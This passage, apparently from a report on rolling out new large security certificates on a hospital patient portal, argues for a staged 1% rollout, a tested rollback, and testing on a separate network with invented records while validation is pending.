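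Cutting back on testing to save time is risky, because a rushed change that locks nurses out of patient records for a morning could do more harm than years of eavesdropping. At the failure rate Tech Times reports for large certificates, switching the whole portal at once would cause about 500 failed logins a day. Trying the change on 1% of logins first would cause about five a day, enough to reveal the problem without overwhelming the help desk. The hospital also needs a tested way to reverse the change.

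Agencies waiting for a certificate can still do this testing. They can run the unvalidated release on a separate network with invented patient records, find the firewalls that mishandle large messages, and train their staff. When the certificate arrives, they should check that it covers the version they tested. They could then begin the real deployment within weeks, instead of starting a project that takes another year.
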